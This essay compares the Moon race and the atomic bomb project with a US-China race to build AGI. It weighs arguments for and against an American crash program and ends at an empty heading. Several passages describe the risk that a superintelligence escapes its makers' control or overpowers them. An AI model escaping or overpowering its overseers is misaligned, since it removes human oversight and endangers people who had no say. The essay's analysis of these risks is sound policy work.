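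On 12 April 1961 the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first human in space. Kennedy considered responding with a Moon landing but hesitated at cost estimates of more than $20 billion, according to American Spacecraft's *Reevaluating NASA's Priorities*. A week after Gagarin's flight, Cuban exiles backed by the CIA failed to overthrow Fidel Castro at the Bay of Pigs. On 20 April, in *Memorandum for Vice President*, Kennedy (1961) asked Lyndon Johnson whether the United States could beat the Soviets with a space laboratory, a trip around the Moon, an uncrewed landing or a crewed one. Kennedy, who did not ask what the country might learn, also asked whether any other program "promises dramatic results in which we could win".

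In *Discussion Notes by the Deputy Administrator*, Dryden saw no chance of beating the Soviet Union with a space laboratory, because Soviet flights had already shown the necessary ability. He saw some chance of being first around the Moon. Von Braun (1961), in *Wernher von Braun to the Vice President of the United States*, called the chance of landing there first "excellent". A landing suited the United States better because it required a rocket that neither country had, so the Soviet head start mattered less and American industry mattered more. In a reply reproduced by American Spacecraft, Johnson recommended a bold program but asked for "every practical precaution" to protect the crews.

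On 8 May, NASA administrator James Webb and defense secretary Robert McNamara set out the case in a joint memorandum. They gave four possible reasons for a space project: science, commerce, military value and prestige. They believed that the United States was behind only in prestige, and that a spectacular success was worth having even if its other benefits were marginal.

Prestige also affected the deadline. Officials first had 1967 in mind, possibly because they expected a Soviet spectacle for the fiftieth anniversary of the Russian Revolution. American Spacecraft's *The NASA Position* recounts that NASA asked for the end of the decade instead, which gave it two more years to solve problems. Kennedy announced that deadline to Congress on 25 May 1961.

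### What the race paid for

Apollo cost $25.8 billion between 1960 and 1973, or about $309 billion in 2025 dollars, according to The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?*. Stine's figure is lower because it covers a narrower set of costs, totaling $19.4 billion, and adjusts for inflation only to 2008, using a general price index. Stine estimates that Apollo took 2.2% of federal spending at its peak, compared with 1% for the atomic bomb project. NASA as a whole reached roughly 4.4% in 1966, according to Kiplinger's *Why We Think NASA's Budget Is Huge (When It's Really Tiny)*.

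Without a race, the same goal attracts less money. Dreier (2026), in *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*, estimates that Apollo's spending peaked at about $42 billion a year in today's money, while Artemis, the current American program to return to the Moon, has averaged about $6 billion a year since 2017. Apollo needed more because NASA had to build much of its infrastructure from nothing, but Dreier also says the early surge of money let engineers work on the hardest problems first.

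The Soviet competition that justified this spending was partly imagined at first. In late 1962 the Soviet government had not committed to a Moon landing and did not believe the Americans were serious, according to NASA's *A Historic Meeting on Spaceflight*. It did not join the race until 1964. American officials had no solid evidence of a Soviet lunar program in 1962, yet they discussed spending another $400 million to land in 1966 instead of 1967.

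Webb and his two deputies opposed the extra money, according to notes by one of the deputies, Robert Seamans, on *James E. Webb's Letter to President Kennedy of 30 November 1962* (Webb 1962). Webb feared that an all-out effort would starve projects on which the landing depended, such as the Centaur rocket, from which NASA was learning to handle liquid hydrogen. Later events supported him. The lunar module, which would carry the astronauts down to the surface, was not ready to land until summer 1969 because of technical problems that NASA doubts any amount of money could have solved sooner.

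### Why an expensive first impresses people

At a White House meeting in November 1962, which he secretly recorded, Kennedy complained that the United States kept claiming to lead in space but nobody believed it. The country had launched more satellites than the Soviets, but the Soviets had the bigger rocket. He compared the problem to a $125 million particle accelerator at Stanford, which he said was wonderful, "but nobody knows anything about it".

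Foreign audiences can't inspect a country's laboratories, so they judge its abilities from what they can see and understand. A feat is convincing if a weaker country could not have managed it, and a high cost helps to show that. Gilady, in *The Price of Prestige*, compares such spending to buying Veblen goods, luxuries that people want more as the price rises, even when a cheaper substitute would work as well. Robots had been reaching the Moon since 1959 and could have done much of the science, but they would not have earned the prestige Kennedy wanted.

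Which feats bring prestige depends on circumstances. Few people judged countries by their rockets before Sputnik, and afterwards even the United States, the stronger power, could not persuade the world to use another measure. A leader whose standing is in doubt may spend the most on such feats. In 1405 the Yongle emperor of China, who had seized the throne from his nephew, sent a fleet with about 26,000 soldiers into the Indian Ocean. Over six voyages his fleets brought home foreign envoys who acknowledged him as their superior, and giraffes that his court passed off as mythical beasts. His successors, who had inherited the throne legitimately, sent one more expedition and then stopped.

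Apollo ended in much the same way. Its spending peaked three years before the landing, and NASA's budget request for 1974 stated that "the planned objectives of the Apollo program have been accomplished". According to The Planetary Society's guide to NASA's budget, space exploration lost political support after the United States won the race.

### Whether Apollo raised American standing

In October 1961, a U.S. Information Agency poll found that 78% of Britons thought the Soviet Union was ahead in space and 7% thought the United States was. In France the figures were 80% and 2%. The agency found the results so embarrassing that it sent them only to the White House and two other agencies.

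By 1969 the USIA was giving Apollo 11, the first landing, its highest priority (Langbart 2019, *Apollo 11*). The agency's director, Shakespeare, told President Nixon in *Memorandum From the Director of the United States Information Agency* that several heads of state had declared a national holiday and that reindeer herders in Lapland had followed the flight by radio. A more systematic USIA survey, reprinted in the State Department's *Report Prepared in Research Service, Office of Research and Assessment*, compared opinion in several countries before and after the landing. The public's view of American science and space achievements had improved, but roughly half of those surveyed wanted the United States to spend more time and money on problems on Earth.

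The USIA had an interest in finding that its campaign had worked, and it measured the effect within about two months of the landing. Admiration for American science is also different from influence over foreign governments. Mercer (2017), in *The Illusion of International Prestige*, doubts that prestige brings such influence. He uses evidence from the Boer War to argue that leaders mistake their own pride or shame for the opinion of others, and that governments discount each other's prestige, so states should not sacrifice much for it.

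The polls of 1961 count against part of this argument, since Kennedy's government did study foreign opinion and had good grounds for thinking that Gagarin had impressed people. But they do not show that the United States lost any allies as a result. Webb told Kennedy that he might not have done so well in the Cuban missile crisis if an American had not already orbited the Earth, but Webb offered no evidence and was discussing his own agency's budget. Mercer may well be right that Apollo gained the United States little influence, but the belief that it would was enough to start a race.

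### Two fatal accidents in 1967

By September 1963 Apollo was so late that its new manager, George Mueller, expected the first landing to slip to 1971. He saved time by testing less. NASA would launch the Saturn rockets complete instead of trying them out stage by stage, and it cut the uncrewed test flights of the largest, the Saturn V, from six to two. On the second of these, in April 1968, the rocket shook violently and two engines shut down early. NASA diagnosed the faults and put a crew on the next Saturn V, which flew them safely around the Moon that December.

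By then, a fire in the cabin of Apollo 1 had killed three astronauts, Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee, during a launch rehearsal on 27 January 1967. NASA's review board could not identify the exact source of the fire but thought an electrical arc the most probable cause. It blamed the conditions that made a spark deadly: a sealed cabin full of pressurised pure oxygen, a lot of flammable material, vulnerable wiring and a hatch that the crew could not open quickly. Because the rocket contained no fuel, NASA had not classed the rehearsal as hazardous, so rescue teams were poorly prepared.

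NASA replaced most of the flammable material, fitted a hatch that opened outwards in seconds and used a mixture of oxygen and nitrogen in the cabin on the launch pad. No American crew flew for more than 20 months.

The race contributed to the fire, but it was not the only cause. When the manufacturer delivered the spacecraft, 113 significant engineering changes were still outstanding, and 623 more change orders followed, which suggests that the schedule was too fast for the design work. But NASA had chosen pure oxygen for its earlier Mercury spacecraft before Kennedy set any deadline, because it made the cabin lighter and simpler. Years of flights without a fire had made the danger easy to overlook, so a slower program might have made the same mistake.

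Political pressure is easier to see in the Soviet accident three months later. No Soviet crew had flown for two years, while the United States had flown ten crewed Gemini missions, and the Soviet leadership wanted a success. The new Soyuz spacecraft was not ready. One uncrewed test craft had gone out of control, another had been lost in an explosion on the launch pad, and a third had come down with a hole burnt through its heat shield. The Soviets still launched Vladimir Komarov in Soyuz 1 on 23 April 1967, planning for him to meet a second crew in orbit.

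One of his spacecraft's solar panels failed to open, so controllers cancelled the second launch and ordered him home. His main parachute then stuck in its container, the reserve tangled, and he died when the capsule hit the ground. The second spacecraft had the same parachute system, so its three cosmonauts might have died too. Soviet engineers enlarged the container, smoothed its inside and resumed uncrewed tests. The next crewed Soyuz flew 18 months later.

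The earlier tests had not revealed the parachute fault, so nobody knowingly launched Komarov with it. But flying a crew before a single test had gone well made a disaster much more likely, and the best explanation for that decision is the wish to catch up with the Americans.

### From rivalry to shared prestige

Kennedy tried twice to replace the race with a joint expedition. He first suggested it to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, in Vienna in June 1961, ten days after announcing the American landing. Khrushchev wasn't interested. His son Sergei later said his father feared that cooperation would show the Americans how weak Soviet missile forces were. Kennedy made the offer publicly at the United Nations in September 1963, when Apollo's cost was causing him trouble at home, and Khrushchev again showed little interest. After Kennedy's death two months later, Congress barred NASA from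 spending money on a joint landing without congressional consent, and the idea faded in the first months of Johnson's presidency.

In 1963 both governments could still hope to win alone. For the Americans, a joint landing would have meant sharing the credit for something they had promised to do better than the Soviets. They became more generous once they had won, since everyone knew whose astronauts had landed and sharing the glory took little away from them. *Stairway to Heaven?* describes the tokens of world unity that the Apollo 11 astronauts took to the Moon, including medals honouring dead Soviet cosmonauts. Ockert (2021) notes in *The (soft) propaganda value of lunar exploration*, a review of Teasel Muir-Harmony's history of the program, that the sense of a shared human event was deliberate.

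Real cooperation followed when relations improved. Nixon and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, signed an agreement in 1972, and in July 1975 an Apollo and a Soyuz docked in orbit. Engineers had designed a docking mechanism with two matching halves so that neither country's spacecraft had to be the passive one.

The International Space Station went much further. Russia joined the American-led project in 1993, after the Soviet Union collapsed. Russia had long experience of running space stations but badly needed money. The United States wanted to share costs and to keep Russian rocket engineers from working for hostile states. Fifteen governments signed the station's main agreement in 1998, and crews have lived on board since 2000.

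A shared achievement can still bring prestige if few states can take part and each partner's contribution is visible. Canada put the robotic arm it built for the International Space Station on its five-dollar note. United Nations peacekeeping lost prestige when it became too easy to join. In 1990 the three largest contributors were Canada, Finland and Austria, but by 2018 they were Ethiopia, Bangladesh and Rwanda. According to a review published by the Independent Institute, Gilady argues that peacekeeping had become too cheap to keep conferring status on middle powers.

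One drawback of excluding countries from a project is that they may build their own version. Since 2011 American law has barred NASA from working directly with China without special approval. China began assembling its own space station in 2021.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Unlike the Moon race, in which spending fell once the Americans had landed, the AI race has no clear finish line. Experts disagree about what would count as AGI, and each new model lets its makers claim another first. The reward for a fast launch can therefore recur every few months for as long as the rivalry lasts, and in the race model with prestige, that reward reduces caution.

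The Soviet Union could also lose the Moon race without losing its security. The landing gave the United States no power over the Soviet Union and did not affect Soviet nuclear missiles. The Soviet government could therefore give up, and until 1989 it denied that it had ever tried to land anyone. A government that accepts the dominance doctrine could not give up so easily, because it would expect to lose its independence. If the doctrine is right, a race to superintelligence would create more pressure to neglect safety than the Moon race did, and sharing the prestige would remove only part of that pressure. If AI mainly brings wealth, the Moon race is a closer comparison, and joint projects that give each country a visible role could do more to reduce the rivalry.

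The accidents of 1967 killed four people who had chosen a dangerous job. Both countries could see that something had gone wrong, stop flying and repair their designs. Because a dead crew also damaged the prestige they were seeking, even hurried officials had a reason to care about safety. The makers of a superintelligence, by contrast, might not notice a fault until the system was beyond their control, and most of the people at risk would have had no say in its launch.

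## The atomic bomb: secrecy, spies and the failed plan for international control

The race for the atomic bomb began with fear of Germany rather than the desire for prestige that drove the race to the Moon. The bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy atomic nuclei such as uranium's. Chemists in Berlin discovered fission in December 1938, and refugee physicists in Britain and the United States, many of them Jewish, feared that Hitler would have a bomb first. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter of warning to President Roosevelt that the physicist Leo Szilard had helped write. Britain started the first concerted bomb program. Roosevelt approved an American program in October 1941, which became the Manhattan Project and tested a bomb in July 1945. Germany had given up the idea of a full bomb program in 1942 and had surrendered two months before the test.

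### When Germany stopped, and when the Allies knew

In June 1942 German physicists told Albert Speer, the armaments minister, that a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war. A bomb project would also have taken labour and materials from weapons the army needed at once. By the end of that year the Germans had decided that a bomb project was unlikely to succeed, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*. They continued small-scale research, mainly on a reactor. The London Review of Books' *War on Heisenberg* supports the view that the physicists wanted only a reactor, and that their leader, Werner Heisenberg, thought a bomb was not feasible.

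British intelligence concluded in January 1944 that German atomic work was confined to small-scale research. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted proof. His Alsos Mission followed the advancing armies in search of German laboratories and scientists, and in November 1944 it found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. Preston (2017) dates Allied knowledge later, to shortly before Germany's surrender. The dates differ mostly because of differing standards for what counts as knowledge. The Allies had strong evidence in 1944 but did not capture the leading scientists and their unfinished reactor until spring 1945.

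The Manhattan Project did not slow down. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, left after hearing in late 1944 that there was no German program to deter. No other scientist resigned for that reason, although Rotblat told Makhijani that he and his colleagues had always worried about a German bomb and never about a Japanese one. Rotblat later recalled that when he asked the others why they stayed, most said they were curious whether the bomb would work. Some hoped it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and a few feared for their careers. Officials had other reasons to continue. They had spent about $2 billion, which Congress would ask about if the project produced nothing, and some already expected the bomb to strengthen the United States against the Soviet Union.

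### What secrecy did to the work

Groves divided the project into compartments, so that most people knew only what their own task required. Much of this secrecy was meant to keep the Germans from learning about the project, according to Wellerstein (2013), in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?*

Richard Feynman, then a young physicist at Los Alamos, later described how secrecy slowed research. A group of technicians ran calculations on punched-card machines without knowing what the calculations were for, and finished three problems in nine months. After Feynman got permission to tell them about the weapon, they finished nine problems in three months. Feynman credited their new enthusiasm, though practice probably helped too.

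Secrecy also made the work more dangerous. The staff of the uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, did not know how much enriched uranium they could safely keep in one place, or that a chain reaction needs much less of it in water. A visiting physicist noticed that they were storing it dangerously. By Richard Feynman's account, the army let him explain the physics to the staff only after Los Alamos said it would not otherwise take responsibility for safety there.

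J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, resisted limiting his scientists to information about their own work and held regular meetings where they discussed one another's problems. This openness helped them design the bomb, but it also gave any spy among them access to far more than his own work.

*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces several bad government decisions to Groves's control of information, which let him win arguments by pointing to his opponents' ignorance. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw American war research, warned in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years, but Groves expected the American monopoly to last up to 20 years. Secrecy rules kept his critics from making their case, and President Truman believed Groves.

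Military planners also didn't know how many bombs the United States had. In January 1946 one group drew up a plan for attacking 17 Soviet cities, which required 196 atomic bombs, including reserves. At the end of that year the United States had about seven.

### Fuchs, Hall and the time they saved

The two most valuable spies at Los Alamos worked for the Soviet Union, which was then an ally, and both had passed the security checks. Klaus Fuchs, a German communist who had fled to Britain, came with the British team, and Groves relied on a British assurance that he was not a security risk. Fuchs gave the Soviets a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, which used explosives to squeeze its core. Theodore Hall, an American who joined the laboratory at 18, approached the Soviets himself because he feared an American monopoly. Because the two men spied independently, Soviet scientists could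 check their reports against each other.

Fuchs confessed in 1950 and went to prison. The US government never charged Hall, because the evidence against him came from decoded Soviet messages that it wanted to keep secret.

The first Soviet bomb, tested on 29 August 1949, was a close copy of the American plutonium bomb. A committee of the US Congress estimated in 1951 that espionage had advanced the Soviet program by at least 18 months. The historian David Holloway thought the Soviet Union could have built a bomb without espionage by 1951 or 1952, roughly two or three years later than it did. These estimates are uncertain because the Soviets needed more than a design. They were also short of uranium and had to build their own reactors and factories. By contrast, a thief who copies an AI's model weights has a finished model and needs only the computers to run it.

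### How secrecy divided an alliance

British scientists concluded in 1941 that an atomic bomb could be built and shared their findings with the Americans. As the American project overtook theirs, US officials began withholding information. Roosevelt and Winston Churchill settled the dispute at Quebec in August 1943, and British scientists joined the Manhattan Project as junior partners. A year later the two leaders agreed to continue full cooperation after the war.

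The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 ended the sharing of atomic secrets with Britain by making it a crime to pass them to any foreign country. News of a Soviet spy ring in Canada that February had hardened opinion in Congress. Most members also knew nothing of the wartime promises to Britain, which Roosevelt had kept secret. Senator Brien McMahon, the act's sponsor, later told Churchill there would have been no such act if the senators had seen the Quebec agreement.

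Britain then built its own bomb. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, told colleagues in October 1946 that he did not want any successor to be talked to by an American secretary of state as he just had been. He wanted a bomb with a Union Jack on it. British leaders wanted the bomb partly for prestige and partly because they could not be sure the United States would defend them. In January 1947 the government decided to go ahead, and it tested a bomb in October 1952. The United States resumed close cooperation in 1958, after Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb.

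The cut-off gave Britain a stronger motive to build its own bomb, though it might have wanted one in any case. The cut-off also came too late to keep the design from the Soviet Union, which already had it from Fuchs and Hall.

### A plan to own the dangerous parts jointly

While Congress was moving to keep the bomb secret, the State Department was studying how to put atomic energy under international control. In January 1946 the United Nations created an Atomic Energy Commission to work on the problem. To prepare the American position, a committee under Dean Acheson, the second-ranking official at the State Department, appointed a board of consultants. David Lilienthal, a manager of public power projects, chaired the board, and Oppenheimer drafted much of its report. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) is usually called the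 Acheson–Lilienthal report.

The consultants first tried to design an inspection system, but decided unanimously that inspection alone would fail. Peaceful and military programs share the same mines and plants for much of the process, so inspectors would have to judge what a government intended to do with its uranium. A single enrichment plant of one common type would need 300 inspectors. Able scientists would find the work dreary, and people who only policed the field would fall so far behind it that they could not recognise a new kind of factory. Governments would also suspect each other of cheating, and that suspicion would give them a reason to cheat.

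Their solution was an international Atomic Development Authority. It would own or lease the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium, run the mines and refineries, operate all plants that could make bomb material, and have the sole right to study atomic explosives. This would make inspection simpler, because any uranium mine that the Authority did not run would automatically be a violation. The Authority would spread its plants among countries, so that if one state seized the plants on its soil, the others would be alarmed and would still have plants on theirs.

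Governments and companies could still do other research and run power reactors under licence, using "denatured" fuel that the consultants wrongly believed was unsuitable for bombs. Their mistake would have left a serious gap in the plan.

The Authority would take control of raw materials first, then production plants and finally weapons research, on a timetable that governments would negotiate. The United States could keep making bombs at first, and enough plants would remain on its territory for it to be in a favourable position if the agreement collapsed.

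The Americans would have to reveal some secrets just to negotiate. Acheson's committee, which included Groves, estimated that these disclosures might save a determined rival up to a year in a five-year program. Spies probably saved the Soviet Union more time than that.

### Baruch's terms and the Soviet reply

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American plan. In his speech of 14 June 1946, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch kept the Authority but added strict punishments. He also insisted that the five great powers, each of which could veto action by the UN Security Council, could not use that veto to escape punishment. Baruch argued that a country which seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, so the others would not have time for a long debate. Delegates praised the speech, but many privately called the veto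 clause "unrealistic", according to Time's *Faces to the Sun*.

The order of steps also favoured the United States, which would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. Zaidi and Dafoe explain that the plan began with a survey of Soviet resources, and that the Soviets would get nothing comparable in return at that stage. The United States could have learned where the Soviet uranium was and then withdrawn. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, objected that the Soviets had only two cards to play, the secrecy of their research and of their uranium supplies, and that his government was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue the game.

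Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with a plan that put disarmament first.

| | Acheson–Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous plants | The Authority owns and runs them | The Authority owns or manages them | States keep them |
| Uranium mines | The Authority runs them | Private companies may keep a role, under the Authority's control | States keep them |
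| First step | Control of raw materials | Survey of raw materials | Ban on atomic weapons |
| When the United States gives up its bombs | At a stage to be negotiated | After controls and punishments are in force | Within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Violations | Seizing a plant warns other states, which can respond | Swift punishment, with no veto | Each state punishes under its own laws, and the veto stays |

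The American delegation pointed out that the Soviet plan contained almost nothing about checking compliance. Cables described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, wanted to answer this criticism. In November 1946 he proposed permanent inspection under the Security Council, and Stalin approved. The Soviets still rejected international ownership and insisted on keeping the veto.

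On 30 December the commission voted ten to none to adopt a report containing Baruch's proposals, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a newspaper article in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The plan went no further, because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

### Why the plan failed

The Carnegie Endowment (2005) emphasises Stalin's refusal to limit Soviet sovereignty or accept a plan that might have locked in the American lead. There is good evidence for this. Stalin had ordered a crash bomb program in August 1945, and Gromyko said 40 years later he was certain Stalin would not have given it up.

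Gromyko added that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his bombs either, and American policy gave Stalin reason to think so. The United States was rapidly reducing its army and relied on the bomb to offset Soviet troops in Europe. OSTI's *International Control*, a US Department of Energy history, says American officials disagreed about the veto but never considered concessions on the rest of the plan. By mid-1946, Zaidi and Dafoe write, both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda.

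An agreement would have been difficult even between sincere governments. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have shown them which Soviet sites to bomb. Because only the United States had the bomb, any order of steps would also have left one side exposed. Either the Americans would have disarmed before they could check for cheating, or the Soviets would have opened their secrets to inspection while the American bombs remained.

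Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure had more than enough causes, and that better American policy would probably not have prevented it. That seems right as long as Stalin was in charge, although Baruch's terms favoured the United States so heavily that they did little to test his willingness to agree. An earlier approach might have had a slightly better chance. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviets about the project and start negotiating before anyone had a bomb. Churchill thought Bohr was close to committing a crime. The Western leaders gave up this chance to build some trust in order to keep the project secret, although Stalin's spies were already telling him about it.

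### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested its first intercontinental ballistic missile, which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. The launch of Sputnik in October made the threat vivid, and a month later an official panel warned Eisenhower that the Soviets were pulling ahead. Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at RAND, recalled that secret estimates in 1958 predicted several hundred Soviet missiles by 1960 or 1961, or possibly sooner. That many missiles might have destroyed most American bombers on the ground, leaving the United States unable to retaliate. Ellsberg and his colleagues worked up to 70 hours a week on the problem, and he did not join the pension plan because he doubted he would live to collect.

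The Soviets had not built those missiles. The first model was expensive and clumsy, and Nikita Khrushchev was bluffing when he boasted of producing missiles "like sausages". In September 1961 American intelligence cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. Ellsberg remembered that four were found, compared with about 40 American missiles.

Some people had gained from the false estimate. The US Air Force, which wanted money for missiles and bombers, gave higher figures than the army and navy, and John F. Kennedy used the supposed missile gap against the Republicans in the 1960 election. Even after the estimate was corrected, the United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. In October 1961 it told the Soviets that it knew how weak they were. A year later Khrushchev sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba, partly to make up for his shortage of long-range ones, and the resulting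 crisis brought the two countries close to nuclear war.

The Soviets made a similar mistake about biological weapons. President Nixon renounced them in 1969 and destroyed the American stocks, but Soviet leaders had no way to confirm this and assumed that the United States was cheating. Partly for that reason, they secretly built the largest biological weapons program in history after signing the treaty that banned such weapons.

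### Whether a government can wait for proof

The lesson is that a government should make sure its rival is racing before starting a crash program, such as the proposed American "Manhattan Project" to build AGI. It could look for leading researchers who stop publishing, unexplained purchases of computing power or a jump in secret spending.

A government may not learn its rival's intentions in time. Roosevelt approved the American program in October 1941, eight months before the meeting with Speer, so no spy could have told him what Germany would decide. If he had waited for the Strasbourg papers while Germany pressed ahead, the United States would have started three years late. Governments can also underestimate a rival's progress. In July 1949 the CIA thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one the following month.

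This reply justifies starting the Manhattan Project in 1941 much better than continuing it unchanged after November 1944. It also matters less if a government can observe what its rival can do. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025) argues that a superintelligence project would need so much computing power and electricity, and so many known researchers, that intelligence agencies could easily distinguish it from ordinary AI development.

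That is probably too optimistic. Spies and satellites can find a large data centre, but companies build enormous ones for commercial AI, and the same chips could train a superintelligence. The Acheson–Lilienthal consultants faced this problem with uranium plants and proposed banning national plants altogether. A ban on large commercial data centres would cost far more.

A country that is ahead has some time to wait for proof that its rival has started a crash program. Suppose two countries would need equally long to finish such a program from the same starting point. If one is six months ahead, it can discover its rival's program six months after it begins, start its own and still finish at the same time. The United States, with its lead of roughly six to nine months, therefore has less reason than China to act on suspicion alone. This reasoning fails if a secret program progresses much faster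 than the leader's ordinary work, as it might once AI can do AI research.

A government that cannot wait can still prepare without committing to finish. For example, it could secure computing power, recruit staff, and set dates when officials who do not run the project must decide whether the original threat still exists. The Manhattan Project had no such review when Rotblat left Los Alamos.

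## The proposal for an American crash program, and the objections

Since 2024 some Americans have proposed a new Manhattan Project to build AGI before China does. The best-known case for hurrying is *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He accepts that a close race would be very dangerous, and argues that the United States should avoid one by getting far ahead.

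### A lead to spend on safety

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compares the effect to the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition had weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced than those of an Iraqi army of similar size. The coalition lost 292 soldiers and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 soldiers and more than 3,000 tanks. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, even against a nuclear power. Better sensors could find the submarines that carry nuclear missiles, tiny drones could sabotage launchers, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile.

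He also expected China to compete seriously once its leaders understood what was at stake. In the decade before he wrote, China had added about as much electricity capacity as the entire United States has. He thought American laboratories were so poorly guarded that China could steal whatever else it needed.

Aschenbrenner considers a treaty against building superintelligence and rejects it. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union could agree to cut their nuclear arsenals because each kept thousands of warheads, so neither could overpower the other by cheating. A superintelligence treaty would be more like a promise to own no nuclear weapons at all. Whoever broke it first might be able to overpower the other within months, and each side would suspect the other of preparing to do so.

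He therefore wants an American-led alliance of democracies to reach superintelligence about two years before China does. The alliance could use part of this lead to delay for six months at a critical moment, or to devote much of its computing power to safety research. A lead of only two months would be too short for either. Once China could see that it was going to lose, the alliance would offer it a deal. China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous systems in exchange for a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise that nobody would interfere in its affairs.

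The race models support part of this argument. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader's safety rises in proportion to its lead. But the American lead in late 2026 is roughly six to nine months, so a six-month delay would use up most or all of it. A crash program would first have to make the lead much longer while keeping China from stealing the results.

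The leader must also want to use its lead to work on safety. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that the United States would. They note that the Trump administration has announced a goal of global dominance in AI but shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would do what its makers intended. The White House accord on safety audits is some evidence of concern, but it does not commit anyone to slow down.

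### The advice to Congress and what followed

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The U.S. government has since spoken of AI as a race, and in September 2026 President Trump declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But the government has not acted as though it were running a crash program, and private companies still build the leading American systems.

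Some of the government's decisions have even helped competitors. Its AI plan of July 2025 endorses open-weight models, which China's laboratories can also download. It has repeatedly loosened export controls and now lets Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues conclude that the government has not consistently tried to race. They add that in early 2025 the government's cost-cutting office set out to dismiss all probationary federal employees, a group that included most of its AI staff.

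This record fits the more modest aim of staying generally ahead of China in technology. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) described that as the dominant view in Washington and stressed that it does not require a race to superintelligence. A government that expected the first superintelligence to determine whether it survived would be very unlikely to sell its main rival the chips to build one.

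### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman accept the assumptions behind the case for racing and argue that those same assumptions make racing self-defeating.

They identify two assumptions. The first is that superintelligence would give its first developer a decisive advantage. This would require a sudden jump in military power, because rivals could match a gradual improvement or intervene before it went too far. The new system would also have to defeat nuclear deterrents. The second assumption is that governments understand all this and put their own survival first.

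If both are true, an American project threatens China's survival, and China has a reason to attack before the project succeeds. It might hope to keep the war small by using cyberattacks or conventional missiles against data centres and chip factories. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of such a war:

- China might not understand what superintelligence would mean. In that case it would not be racing, and the United States would have nobody to race against.
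- The United States might hide its project. But the project's energy use, construction sites and supply chains would probably give it away.
- China might expect to win the race itself and so prefer not to fight. That requires a close contest, in which neither side has time to spare for safety.

Espionage creates a similar problem. If Chinese spies can steal the American research, the United States does not get much of a lead, but if they cannot, China has more reason to attack.

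The second danger is loss of control. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely it is in general, but they argue that it would be worse and more likely if the assumption of a decisive advantage is true. A system that could overpower every foreign army could overpower its makers' army too. Only extremely fast progress would produce such a system before rivals caught up, and fast progress leaves researchers little time to replace methods of control that stop working.

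The third danger is a coup, which could happen even if the United States wins and its system obeys. The few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, so they could seize power much more easily. Aschenbrenner hopes that the American constitutional tradition would restrain them, but a hurried, secret project would give Congress, the courts and the public little opportunity to create the necessary checks. This objection is hard for him to dismiss, because he himself warns that a dictator with a superintelligence could make his rule permanent.

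Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries are in a coordination game, like the one in RAND's model when racing is dangerous enough. They illustrate it with payoffs of 10 to each country if both hold back and 1 to each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and its rival gets 0. A country that thinks its rival will hold back with probability p can expect 10p from holding back and 2p + (1 − p) from racing, so it should hold back whenever p is above one in nine. Even inspections that are far from perfect could give it that much confidence.

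That result depends heavily on the payoff of 2 for racing alone. If racing alone were worth 9, the country would need p above one half. If it were worth more than 10, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma, and no amount of trust would be enough. Anyone who thinks the United States could win safely will put the value much higher than 2.

Katzke and Futerman also show how a rational government could decide to race. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control if they build a superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if they don't. If they think Chinese domination would be as bad as extinction, they will build one. An agreement would change their minds only if it cut the chance of China building one to below 10%.

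A defender of racing would probably reject the assumption that both governments understand the stakes at the same time. Aschenbrenner writes of what will happen once the Chinese leadership "wakes up". He thinks the United States should hurry because China will race later, and the United States can build the longest lead while China is still slow. If he is right, the United States can have a good reason to race even if China's leaders do not yet understand the stakes.

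The risk of war would remain. A project on this scale would itself alert China's leaders that they were far behind a rival close to a decisive advantage, which is when a government has most reason to strike. Aschenbrenner admits that the incentives for first strikes would at first be "tremendous". His plan therefore also depends on China fearing American retaliation more than losing the race.

### Deterrence by sabotage

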